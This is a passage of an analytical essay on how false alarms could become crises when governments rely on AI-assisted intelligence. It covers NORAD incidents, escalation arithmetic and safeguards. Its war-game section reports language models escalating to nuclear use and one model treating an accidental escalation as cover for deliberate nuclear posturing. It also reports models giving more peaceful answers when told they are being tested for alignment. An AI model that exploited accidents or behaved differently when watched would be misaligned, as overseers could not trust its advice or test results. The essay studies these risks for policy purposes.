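Senators Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four cases went as far as a threat assessment conference. None reached a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president, and no such conference had ever taken place. Survivorship bias cannot easily explain why there were none, because the country would probably have survived a few missile attack conferences called by mistake. If officers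 had often come within one decision of war, the senators should have found some of these conferences.

These figures suggest that American procedures stopped most false alarms early, at least in those 18 months. They are little help in judging the Soviet side, for which there is no comparable public count, or a severe crisis, when officers might find the same false signal easier to believe. The repeat on June 6, 1980 is also a reason not to trust the first repair after a failure.

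Near misses can also look more dangerous in hindsight than they were. Miles suggests that the Able Archer story has lasted partly because it is a gripping tale with spies and missiles. Even basic facts can change as people retell a story. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call in the middle of the night reporting a Soviet attack and was about to wake the president when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists puts it in June 1980. The two alarms had different causes, so the lesson to draw from the call depends on which one it was.

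### What a written assessment lacks

The most important check in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 was that officers at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's analysis on one display with data from some of the sensors on another. A commander who reads an AI-assisted report usually has only the analysis. A report about another state's intentions can't be checked against sensor data at all. The nearest equivalent is a separate source, which may be hard to find.

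People are also less likely to catch a language model's error by noticing absurd numbers. The faulty chip put 2s in random places, and the result looked like nonsense, but a language model's false report of an attack might well include a plausible number of missiles. Checking the report against the political situation offers little protection either, because a model with access to the news can produce an account that fits the current crisis.

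A written report often leaves more time for checking than a missile alarm does. Petrov had minutes, while an analyst who suspects a ship's cargo may have days before the ship reaches port. But an alarm on NORAD's screens set off a conference in which several command posts compared their data, whereas a written report may set off nothing similar, so its readers can fail to check it despite having the time. In the ship episode of 2026, officials found the error only when aircraft were already in the air.

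The source of a written error is also harder to find and repair. NORAD's engineers found their faulty chip by running the same equipment until the mistake happened again. An investigator who repeats an analyst's question to a chatbot may get a different answer, and even if the chatbot repeats the false claim, there may be no broken part to replace.

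## How does one state's false alarm become a crisis between two?

A false alarm becomes a crisis between two states when one of them acts on it, the other sees this and takes precautions, and the first treats those precautions as proof that its warning was right. Scholars call this inadvertent escalation, meaning a conflict that neither side sought but that grows because one side misreads the other's actions.

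### How a precaution turns into evidence

Suppose the base commander at Port Sorrel, the invented port from the earlier example, receives the language model's report of "coordinated preparations for an attack". The commander doubts it but sends nine warships to sea that night, because ships in harbor are easy targets. Across the strait, the rival's radar operators see a fleet leave port with no exercise announced. As a precaution, the rival moves its mobile missile launchers out of their barracks and spreads its aircraft over several airfields. The next morning, when the analysts at Port Sorrel are about to withdraw the report, they receive a satellite photograph of the launchers that seems to support it.

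The photograph is genuine, and it is far better evidence than the film slogans and firework videos behind the first report. But the launchers moved because the ships did, and an analyst who overlooks this will greatly overestimate the danger. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 percent before the photograph, and the rival would move its launchers 90 percent of the time if it were preparing to attack. On an ordinary day it moves them only 5 percent of the time. An analyst who uses that figure gets a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, and raises the chance of an attack to about 15 percent. But if the rival would move its launchers 80 percent of the time after seeing a fleet leave port, even with no attack planned, the correct ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the chance stays at about 1 percent.

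The analyst can make this correction only if they know what their own side did the night before. But intelligence services mainly watch foreign forces, and the people who study satellite pictures may never learn of a secret order to their own fleet. A warning program that takes in data only about the rival cannot make the correction.

RSIS points out that leaders often need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a warning means, because doing nothing may seem riskier. Yet the other state can mistake extra surveillance for a search for targets, and talks with allies for an effort to build a coalition. The first government then has to interpret a situation that its own precautions have changed.

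An interception skips some of these steps. If armed sailors board the rival's ship, the rival will probably find out at once and have to decide what to do while the two crews face each other. A fleet, by contrast, can return to port, and the rival may never notice that it left.

The Six-Day War of 1967 followed a similar sequence, without any AI. On May 13 the Soviet Union told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt sent its army into the Sinai desert, toward the Israeli border, and Israel called up its reserves. Egypt then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on June 5 Israel attacked. The false report was only one cause of the war. Egypt's chief of staff visited Syria within a day or so and found no sign of the reported troops, but President Nasser went ahead, partly to protect his standing among Arab governments. By June both countries were responding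 to real armies, so correcting the original report would no longer have removed the danger.

### A simple model of the feedback

A short calculation shows how much depends on how readily each state reacts. Let *g* be the probability that an alert in one state provokes an alert in the other. The first alert then leads to a second with probability *g*, to a third with probability *g*², and so on. The expected number of further alerts is:

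*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = *g* / (1 − *g*)

| Chance that an alert provokes another (*g*) | Expected further alerts | Chance of at least five further alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |

Raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds less than one alert on average, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three. A small increase in how strongly states react to each other therefore adds the most alerts when they already react strongly.

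The two states may differ in how likely they are to answer an alert with one of their own. Let *b* be the chance that the rival answers an alert at Port Sorrel, and *a* the chance that Port Sorrel answers one by the rival. After a first alert at Port Sorrel, the expected number of further alerts is *b*(1 + *a*) / (1 − *ab*). If both chances are 0.8, the expected number is 4, as before. If the rival's chance falls to 0.2 while Port Sorrel's stays at 0.8, it is only 0.43. A government that seldom answers alerts can therefore end most of these chains, even if the other still answers most alerts.

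The model treats every alert as equally serious, though moving aircraft into shelters is far less serious than loading nuclear weapons. It also keeps *g* constant. In a real crisis, *g* might rise as the alerts become more frightening, or fall as leaders recognize the danger and start to talk. The model leaves out allies, whose involvement could mean that one alert sets off several others. If each alert sets off an average of one or more, the expected number of alerts grows without limit. The model also has no step from alert to fighting, so it cannot give the probability of war.

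Nobody has measured *g* for any pair of states, and past crises show that it can be low. In October 1973 the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East. Soviet leaders decided not to answer with an alert of their own.

### If both sides use automated warning

Automated warning could raise *g* even without making mistakes, because it could help states detect more of each other's alerts. An alert provokes a response only if the rival detects it and then decides to act. Suppose each state detects half of the other's alerts and responds to 80 percent of those it detects, so that *g* is 0.4. If better software lets both states detect 90 percent, *g* rises to 0.72, and the expected number of further alerts rises from about 0.7 to 2.6.

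A separate problem arises when both states make the same error. The solar storm that disturbed navigation around Port Sorrel would have disturbed it across the strait as well. If both countries' systems misclassified the disturbance as jamming, both countries might raise their readiness on the same evening. Each would then discover the other's alert and treat it as confirmation, although neither alert was a response to the other.

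Better software could also reduce *g*. A program with access to the fleet's orders could warn analysts that the launchers moved six hours after the ships did, probably in response. More frequent satellite pictures could show a government that its rival was standing down, giving it a reason to do the same. Whether automation calms or worsens a crisis therefore depends on the data it includes and on what the officers who receive its alerts are ordered to do.

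### What makes a chain harder to stop

Short decision times make a response more likely because leaders have to act before anyone has checked the warning. The pressure is worst when a state fears losing its forces to a first strike. Such fears can be reasonable, as Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first day of the 1967 war, much of it on the ground. If both sides have weapons that could strike first but would not survive an attack, each has a reason to fire early and knows that the other does too. Missile submarines at sea reduce this pressure because a government that expects them to survive an attack can wait before firing.

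Public pressure makes it harder to stand down. A government can quietly lower its readiness if it never announced raising it, but once it has told its citizens that an attack is coming, it must either admit a mistake or explain why it is doing nothing. The rival's government may face the same problem once its own newspapers report the accusation.

During a war, stray missiles, jammed signals and suspicious ships become more common, and troops may already have permission to fire. A crisis also makes a false alarm easier to believe, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The false report about the Chinese ship circulated during the war with Iran.

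### Two missiles that did not start a war

In 2022 missiles landed in two countries that had good reason to suspect an attack, and neither country fired back.

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have a long history of war. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile, which was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, but India gave no warning during the flight. Pakistan made the incident public the next day, and on March 11 India admitted the launch, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. India later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

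Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire at India but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. If that is true, Pakistan had already taken the second step in the chain and went no further because it was unsure of India's intention.

On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometers from Ukraine. Russia had fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine that day, and the Associated Press, citing a single anonymous American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. An attack on Poland could have brought NATO into the war. Poland's government held an emergency meeting and raised the readiness of some military units. President Biden soon said that the missile was unlikely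 to have come from Russia, given its path. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile, and the Associated Press withdrew its story.

Time helped in both cases. Pakistan had two days between the crash and India's admission, and Poland had a night to collect tracking data. Both governments could wait because in each case the missile had already landed and no others followed. A state warned of an attack still to come has less freedom to wait, since waiting may mean being struck first. The two incidents are therefore better evidence that states can respond to an accident without escalating than that they would ignore a false warning.

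Physical facts also raised doubts. India was unlikely to start a war with a single missile that had no live warhead, and the path of the missile in Poland suggested that it was not fired from Russia. AI might have helped, because software can quickly compare a missile's track with possible launch sites. It might also have done harm by turning the first news report into a confident alert without mentioning that the report had a single anonymous source.

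Restraint may have depended even more on what the governments wanted. Neither Poland nor the United States wanted to fight Russia, and India and Pakistan had mostly observed a ceasefire in Kashmir since February 2021. Faster software would not have removed these reasons for caution. Pakistan might have reacted very differently to the same Indian missile in May 2025, when the two countries were deliberately firing at each other. AI would remove the time to think mainly if a government used its speed to respond sooner.

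### Early war games with language models

If leaders consult language models in a crisis, the models' advice could affect how strongly each side reacts. Researchers have studied this by having models play war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) reports an experiment on five language models. In each run, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, it chose every nation's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model completed ten runs in each of three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral one with no initial event. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

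All five models escalated early on, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. In the neutral situation, about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, as were about 7 percent of those taken by GPT-4-Base, which lacked the safety training of public chatbots. Even the neutral situation included some conflict, because the researchers had given some nations opposing goals.

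*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. The simulated players hardly disagreed in their discussions, and describing them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome.

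These models are now obsolete, and their behavior was easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of the eight-nation game with a small Mistral model. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but a model whose behavior changes this much after an instruction of fewer than 50 words could presumably become more aggressive after a different one. The study also did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals.

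### The King's College London games

More capable models still escalated in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear step, anything from a show of force to an all-out strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

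Deadlines had a strong effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it was usually restrained and lost every time. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it won 75 percent of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A deadline for winning differs from having ten minutes to check a missile warning, but either can make a decision-maker think that waiting means losing.

The game also included accidents. When a side chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. That side knew about the accident, but its rival saw only the action. This is close to a false alarm, because the rival sees evidence of an intention that does not exist. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. In both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident replaced it. Only Gemini chose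 all-out war deliberately, in a scenario about fear of a first strike.

Some models treated their own accidents as an opportunity. In one game, Claude noted that its rival did not know an escalation had been accidental, and that this might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Payne's main analysis does not compare how rivals responded to accidental and deliberate moves, so it cannot show whether the models allowed for the possibility that a rival's escalation was an accident.

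Claude could also describe how two states can increase each other's fear, but this did not reliably lead it to show restraint. In one game it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another it recognized a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply, reasoning that backing down would encourage its rivals.

The rules help explain why the games were so violent. The side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games.

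### One model, three very different results

Researchers tested GPT-5.2 in several of these studies, and its behavior depended heavily on the study's design. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country in a board game. The country was the only one with nuclear weapons and could win by using them. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 English-language trials, including the 30 in which its side was already certain to win.

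The language of the reasoning also mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English trials in which its side was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to reason in English, the launch rate was 93 percent, compared with 37 percent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. A real adviser's behavior might therefore differ from what a test shows, since its instructions might differ by much more than one sentence.

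GPT-5.2 behaved far more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country each model advised. All eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers on escalation. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Across all models, that share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States.

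The advice was often inconsistent, which a president who asked only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the same wording but the answer options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

### Has any war game tested a false alarm?

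None of these studies describes a test in which players receive a false warning of an attack. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game, could have shown how models respond to true warnings. It was designed to alert a player to an incoming enemy missile, but only if that player could see an enemy missile silo, and the alert never went off in any match. In all 46 matches that ended with a nuclear strike, the losing model never launched a missile, and it is unknown whether a warning would have made it fire back.

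| Study | Players | Nearest thing to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five models, each playing eight nations | None; the invasion and the cyberattack were real within the game |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts and three models | A weapon misfire that players knew was unintended |
| Payne | Three models | Accidental escalation that looked deliberate to the rival |
| Touchent | Nine models, one decision each time | None; the rival could not retaliate |
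| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | None described |
| *Age of LLM* | Models playing one against one | A missile warning that never went off |

In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, an American weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia at sea. All the players were on the American side and knew that the weapon had not worked as intended. The study would have been a closer test of how one state's error becomes a crisis between two if someone had played China and had to decide whether the United States had meant to attack.

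A proper test would give a model the same crisis several times and change only the warning, which would rest on radar and satellite data in some versions and on one AI-written report with no sources in others. Researchers could then count how often the model recommended checking before acting. Jensen and colleagues' questions could not measure this well, because the listed answers did not include asking for more information. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above", and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation.

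### Do war games predict advice to real leaders?

Models may behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average over 6,400 answers was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the questions with one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models reported less willingness.

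The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models. With it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. A model that seems peaceful in an open safety test might therefore give more aggressive advice to a general. But the experiment compared two artificial questions, and neither closely resembles a request from a military staff with its own documents and rules.

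Models may also give more measured answers about real events than in games. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, a 2026 study, examined how models assessed a war in the Middle East as it unfolded. It found that they did not default to sensational predictions of a world war, though they identified the risk that a stray missile could accidentally draw in an alliance, which was the danger at Przewodów. But the models only had to assess the war, and it is easier to do that calmly than to decide what to do when one's own side is losing.

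Real leaders would also receive a model's advice through people. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president can reject a recommendation, ask for another option or telephone the rival. The war games mostly removed these choices, so they are weak evidence of how often AI advice would lead to war, though they are better evidence that small changes in instructions can greatly change the advice.

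For now, AI probably influences leaders more through intelligence reports than through recommendations to attack. Desmarais cites American media reports that the US military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 and in preparing one against Iran's supreme leader. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute, told her he believed Claude had done more mundane work, such as collecting or analyzing satellite images.

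A false report could still affect later advice if someone pasted it into another model's instructions. Jensen and colleagues tested something similar by adding two sentences to their escalation scenarios, one describing a threat to the country's survival or interests and the other mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The researchers did not test the threat sentence alone, so the mention of a nuclear strike may have caused some or all of the increase.

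## What could stop a false alarm before anyone acts on it?

A false alarm is easiest to stop while people can still check it against the original evidence. The most useful safeguards give a specific person access to the sources and enough time to read them, and AI can help with the comparison. American intelligence rules already require some of these safeguards, but they may not apply to everyone who writes a warning. Agreements between states mostly concern missiles and launch decisions, and few cover intelligence reports.

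### The case that AI reduces false alarms

AI can also find mistakes. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects it to help analysts test their conclusions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article also describes a National Security Agency program that translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can pick out the relevant few among millions of intercepted messages. An analyst with such tools can look at far more evidence that might contradict a warning, such as the GPS complaints from outside Port Sorrel.

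Software can also check a finished report. It splits the report into separate claims and searches the sources for passages about each one. A model then classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. If one claim is that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts, but the manifest lists only vacuum pumps, the program can flag the claim as unsupported.

Evidence that this reduces false warnings of attack is mostly indirect. GPT-5's success at sorting network alerts suggests that a strong model could dismiss many routine false alarms. But Ellis was describing a plan rather than measured results. RSIS argues more modestly that faster warning can strengthen readiness and deterrence.

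However, more data contains more coincidences. In 2023 the American agency that analyzes satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 data points a second, according to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. A model that checks another model's work may repeat its mistakes, especially if the two are the same model, and it cannot compare sources that an earlier filter removed. The argument is strongest when a different model or a person checks each claim against documents that the first model did not choose.

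### Testing on quiet days and misleading material

An intelligence service can measure a warning system's false alarms by running it on months when no attack came, since every alarm in those months is false. If the daily false-alarm rate is *r* and each day is independent, the chance of getting through *n* days without a false alarm is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*. Testers therefore need about 3,000 quiet days without an alarm, or more than eight years, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. They can replay old posts through the system much faster than that, but if the model was trained after the events, its training data may already show that no attack followed.

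Testers should also add material that resembles a threat, such as film slogans, old battle footage and cargo with both civilian and military uses. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that a test on clean documents would make a model look better than it is. The test also has to include real attacks, or a system that never raises an alarm would pass.

Such testing takes time, and Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. The Pentagon also now has fewer independent testers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that reviews new weapons and military programs. It lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office has since removed its reports from its public website because, a Pentagon official said, adversaries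 could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. Even less is public about the AI on classified networks. In July 2026 Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details about testing and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*.

Testing would probably not have caught the false cargo finding, because tests measure how often a system errs and don't check each answer it later gives an analyst. If tests had found many errors about ambiguous equipment, the military might have required a specialist to check such answers. But if the analyst used an ordinary public chatbot, the military may never have tested it.

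### Letting a model answer "unknown"

A model that can answer "the documents do not identify the cargo" gives an analyst a reason to keep looking. Developers can encourage such answers by penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know," as Kalai and colleagues proposed. An agency can also allow "unknown" as an answer in its own software. These steps may not help much when a question assumes something false, because models often fail to notice the false assumption.

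Every "unknown" also creates work. Suppose an agency gives a model 1,000 questions about ships' cargoes, ten of which are about real weapons parts, and the model returns "unknown" for 200. If those 200 were spread evenly, they would include two of the ten, but they probably include more because smugglers have good reason to describe their goods vaguely. The agency will miss those shipments if it treats "unknown" as "harmless", but having a person check all 200 cases, at half an hour each, will take 100 hours.

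In the case of the Chinese ship, allowing the chatbot to answer "unknown" might have prevented the report if the chatbot invented the item because it had no information. If it misread a real entry, it might well have given the same wrong answer.

### Links from each claim to its source

*Intelligence Community Directive 206* (ICD 206), a rule on citing sources for American intelligence agencies, dates from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets common standards for the agencies. The directive's text, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires enough information for readers to find the sources and judge their quality. Federal News Network reports that a companion standard signed on December 2, 2024 covers the citation of public and commercial data,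 including services powered by AI. MeriTalk reports that it also covers generative AI tools.

A citation for a chatbot's claim has to link to the document the chatbot used, preferably to the exact line. Naming only the chatbot would give a reader almost nothing to check. Someone also has to open the link, because a model can attach respectable sources to a false claim, as Grok did with the fake video of a strike on Tel Aviv.

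A reader with permission to see a source can open the link in a minute or two, but an intercept may be too secret for the officer who has to act on it. In 1941, Army and Navy leaders in Hawaii had orders to share warnings with as few people as possible. According to Copple, the Navy did not give its war warning to the Army's intelligence staff or tell them that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. An agency can reduce this problem by giving at least one reviewer full access, even if the commander sees only a summary. Some claims may also have no citation, because ICD 206 tells agencies to avoid exhaustive lists of sources.

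A link to the manifest would have been the technical safeguard most likely to expose the false cargo finding. The reader could have checked whether the manifest listed the item and how it was described, though a specialist might still have had to judge what the item was for.

### Labels on AI-written text

A rule on labeling was probably still in force on paper when the report about the ship circulated in spring 2026. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, came with a framework that barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. President Trump did not revoke the memorandum and its associated guidance until June 5, 2026. But the word "solely" left a large gap, because the analyst could have argued that the analysis was not based on AI alone if a person had chosen the question and accepted the answer.

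A label may also have little effect on readers. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people followed a well-tested AI nearly as often as a well-tested human analyst. A general label will mean even less if the CIA gives all its analysts AI "co-workers", because almost every report will then carry the label. A label that specifies what the AI did would be more useful. For example, a reader could read on if the AI had only corrected the grammar, but phone the analyst if it had identified the cargo and nobody had checked the manifest.

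Labels take seconds to add, but an officer who distrusts AI might dismiss a true warning because of the label. This is less likely if the label also lists the checks that people have made. A specific label might well have stopped the planning for the ship's interception early on, while a vague one could easily have gone unread in the small print.

### A second source

Requiring independent corroboration greatly reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose that each of two independent sources gives a warning before 80 percent of attacks and on 1 percent of quiet days. If a service waits for both to give a warning, it will have a false alarm on only 0.01 percent of quiet days, but it will miss 36 percent of attacks instead of 20 percent. That increase may be acceptable when deciding whether to board a ship, but it is a serious drawback when deciding whether to tell soldiers to take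 shelter.

Several kinds of evidence supported one another before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence warned their governments three months earlier. Russia then moved large forces toward the border, and on February 19 it set up field hospitals nearby, according to Copple. Troops can gather for a bluff or an exercise, but field hospitals are a stronger sign that an army expects casualties. France and Germany still did not believe President Putin was serious, so even good corroboration may not persuade every government.

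A rule could have caught the error about the Chinese ship only if it required each source to identify the cargo on its own. Requiring two kinds of intelligence would not have been enough, because the chatbot had already combined two. Checking each source separately is slow. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive computer-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies' input, validation of the sources or approval. The article treats these delays as friction that agencies should reduce by redesigning the process. Some of the waiting is surely wasteful, but it also gives other agencies a chance to object.

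### A named reviewer and the "human in the loop"

Officials often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person has to approve what a system recommends. Many people were in the loop in the ship episode, from the analyst to the officers who planned the boarding. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

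A human reviewer who sees only the finished report can do little to stop a false alarm. If true and false reports have the same format, tone and stated confidence, a reviewer who rejects 20 percent of the false ones will also reject about 20 percent of the true ones, and a stricter reviewer will reject more of both. A reviewer who can also read the sources might reject 80 percent of the false reports and only 5 percent of the true ones. Some reviewers will happen to know something relevant, such as who owns a ship named in the report, but a safeguard should not depend on that.

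More reviewers may not help if each assumes that another has checked the sources. Making one named person responsible for the check is probably better, and this approach was also the most reliable fix for the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. Companies that use AI similarly hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

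The reviewer needs access to the sources, time to read them and authority to stop the report. If an office produces 40 reports a day and each check takes an hour, it needs five full-time reviewers. It could reserve the full check for reports that might lead to the use of force, as long as someone recognizes them in time. When a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials, a reviewer who opened the manifest would have had a good chance of catching the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no public information about which checks the report went through.

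### A pause before acts that cannot be undone

RSIS proposes four questions for a government to ask before it acts on an AI-assisted warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does the response create commitments that are hard to withdraw? Does it limit later choices before anyone understands the situation well enough? Putting armed sailors on a Chinese ship raises all four concerns, unlike calling in extra analysts, which raises none.

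Commanders could take quiet, reversible steps immediately but would have to wait for a check of the sources before doing anything irreversible. The value of the pause depends on how much harm a delay would do. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true, *c* the share of false alarms that the check would catch, C_F the harm from acting on a false alarm and C_D the harm from the delay if the threat is real. The pause is worthwhile when:

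(1 − *p*) × *c* × C_F > *p* × C_D

Suppose a warning is 90 percent likely to be true and a check catches only half of false alarms. Pausing to run the check still makes sense if acting on a false alarm would do more than 18 times as much harm as delaying the response to a true warning.

Delay usually does little harm when the target is a merchant ship. A ship moving at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and a patrol aircraft can keep track of it, as American forces did with the Yinhe for weeks in 1993. Waiting does more harm if the ship is about to enter a port where the United States could not board it. If a missile may land within 15 minutes, there is only time to compare one sensor with another. RSIS accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous.

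A rule that delayed only irreversible acts would still have allowed precautions in the two cases usually cited against waiting for more certainty, Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. The commanders in Hawaii could have put their forces on alert, and Israel could have called up its reserves sooner. Both steps were reversible, although a call-up is visible and expensive.

The officials who examined the report shortly before the planned boarding did the check that a required pause would have called for. A written rule would have required that check before the aircraft took off, whether or not anyone became suspicious.

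### The rules in force in the United States and NATO

ODNI's *ICD 203*, also from January 2015, is the main American standard for analysis. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. They must also explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. An unsupported sentence about nuclear cargo would violate several of these requirements, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

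Intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that these standards suit a time when information was scarce and secret and leaders relied on long written reports. It warns that following them can become a bureaucratic exercise. The standards also do not govern the AI-assisted analysis that leaders can now buy from private companies.

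The directives may not have applied to the report about the ship either. They bind the 18 organizations of the US intelligence community, which do not include US Special Operations Command. Military intelligence doctrine does contain similar standards. ICD 206 also covers only the types of product that each agency designates, and a brief report about a cargo might not have been one of them.

Rules specific to AI are still changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced National Security Memorandum 25 on June 5. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure it is reliable and controllable. It set deadlines of early September for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and early October for training courses and standard testing methods. The president's advisers review the testing methods before publication, and parts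 may remain classified. In summer 2026, ODNI was still preparing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*.

NSPM-11 does not require AI-written analysis to be labeled or checked against its sources. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of supporting civil liberties only in words. The loss of the labeling rule for intelligence reports is a fair reason for concern. But the revocation the senators criticized probably does not explain the ship episode, which seems to have happened before it.

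Other policies cover different problems. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons, so it doesn't cover sailors sent to board a ship because of a chatbot's error. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the subject is still weapons. NATO's revised AI strategy lists principles such as explainability and traceability, according to RSIS. Traceability could justify a rule about linking claims to sources, but an officer would still need a procedure for applying it. The bill from Coons and Reed was only a proposal in Congress when the ship story appeared.

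### Hotlines and agreements between states

If a false alarm passes every check at home, the other government may still be able to correct it. Most existing agreements concern missiles or the decision to use nuclear weapons:

| Measure | Parties | What it covers | Does it reach an intelligence report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1963 | United States and Soviet Union, now Russia | Any urgent message | Yes, if a leader chooses to ask about the report |
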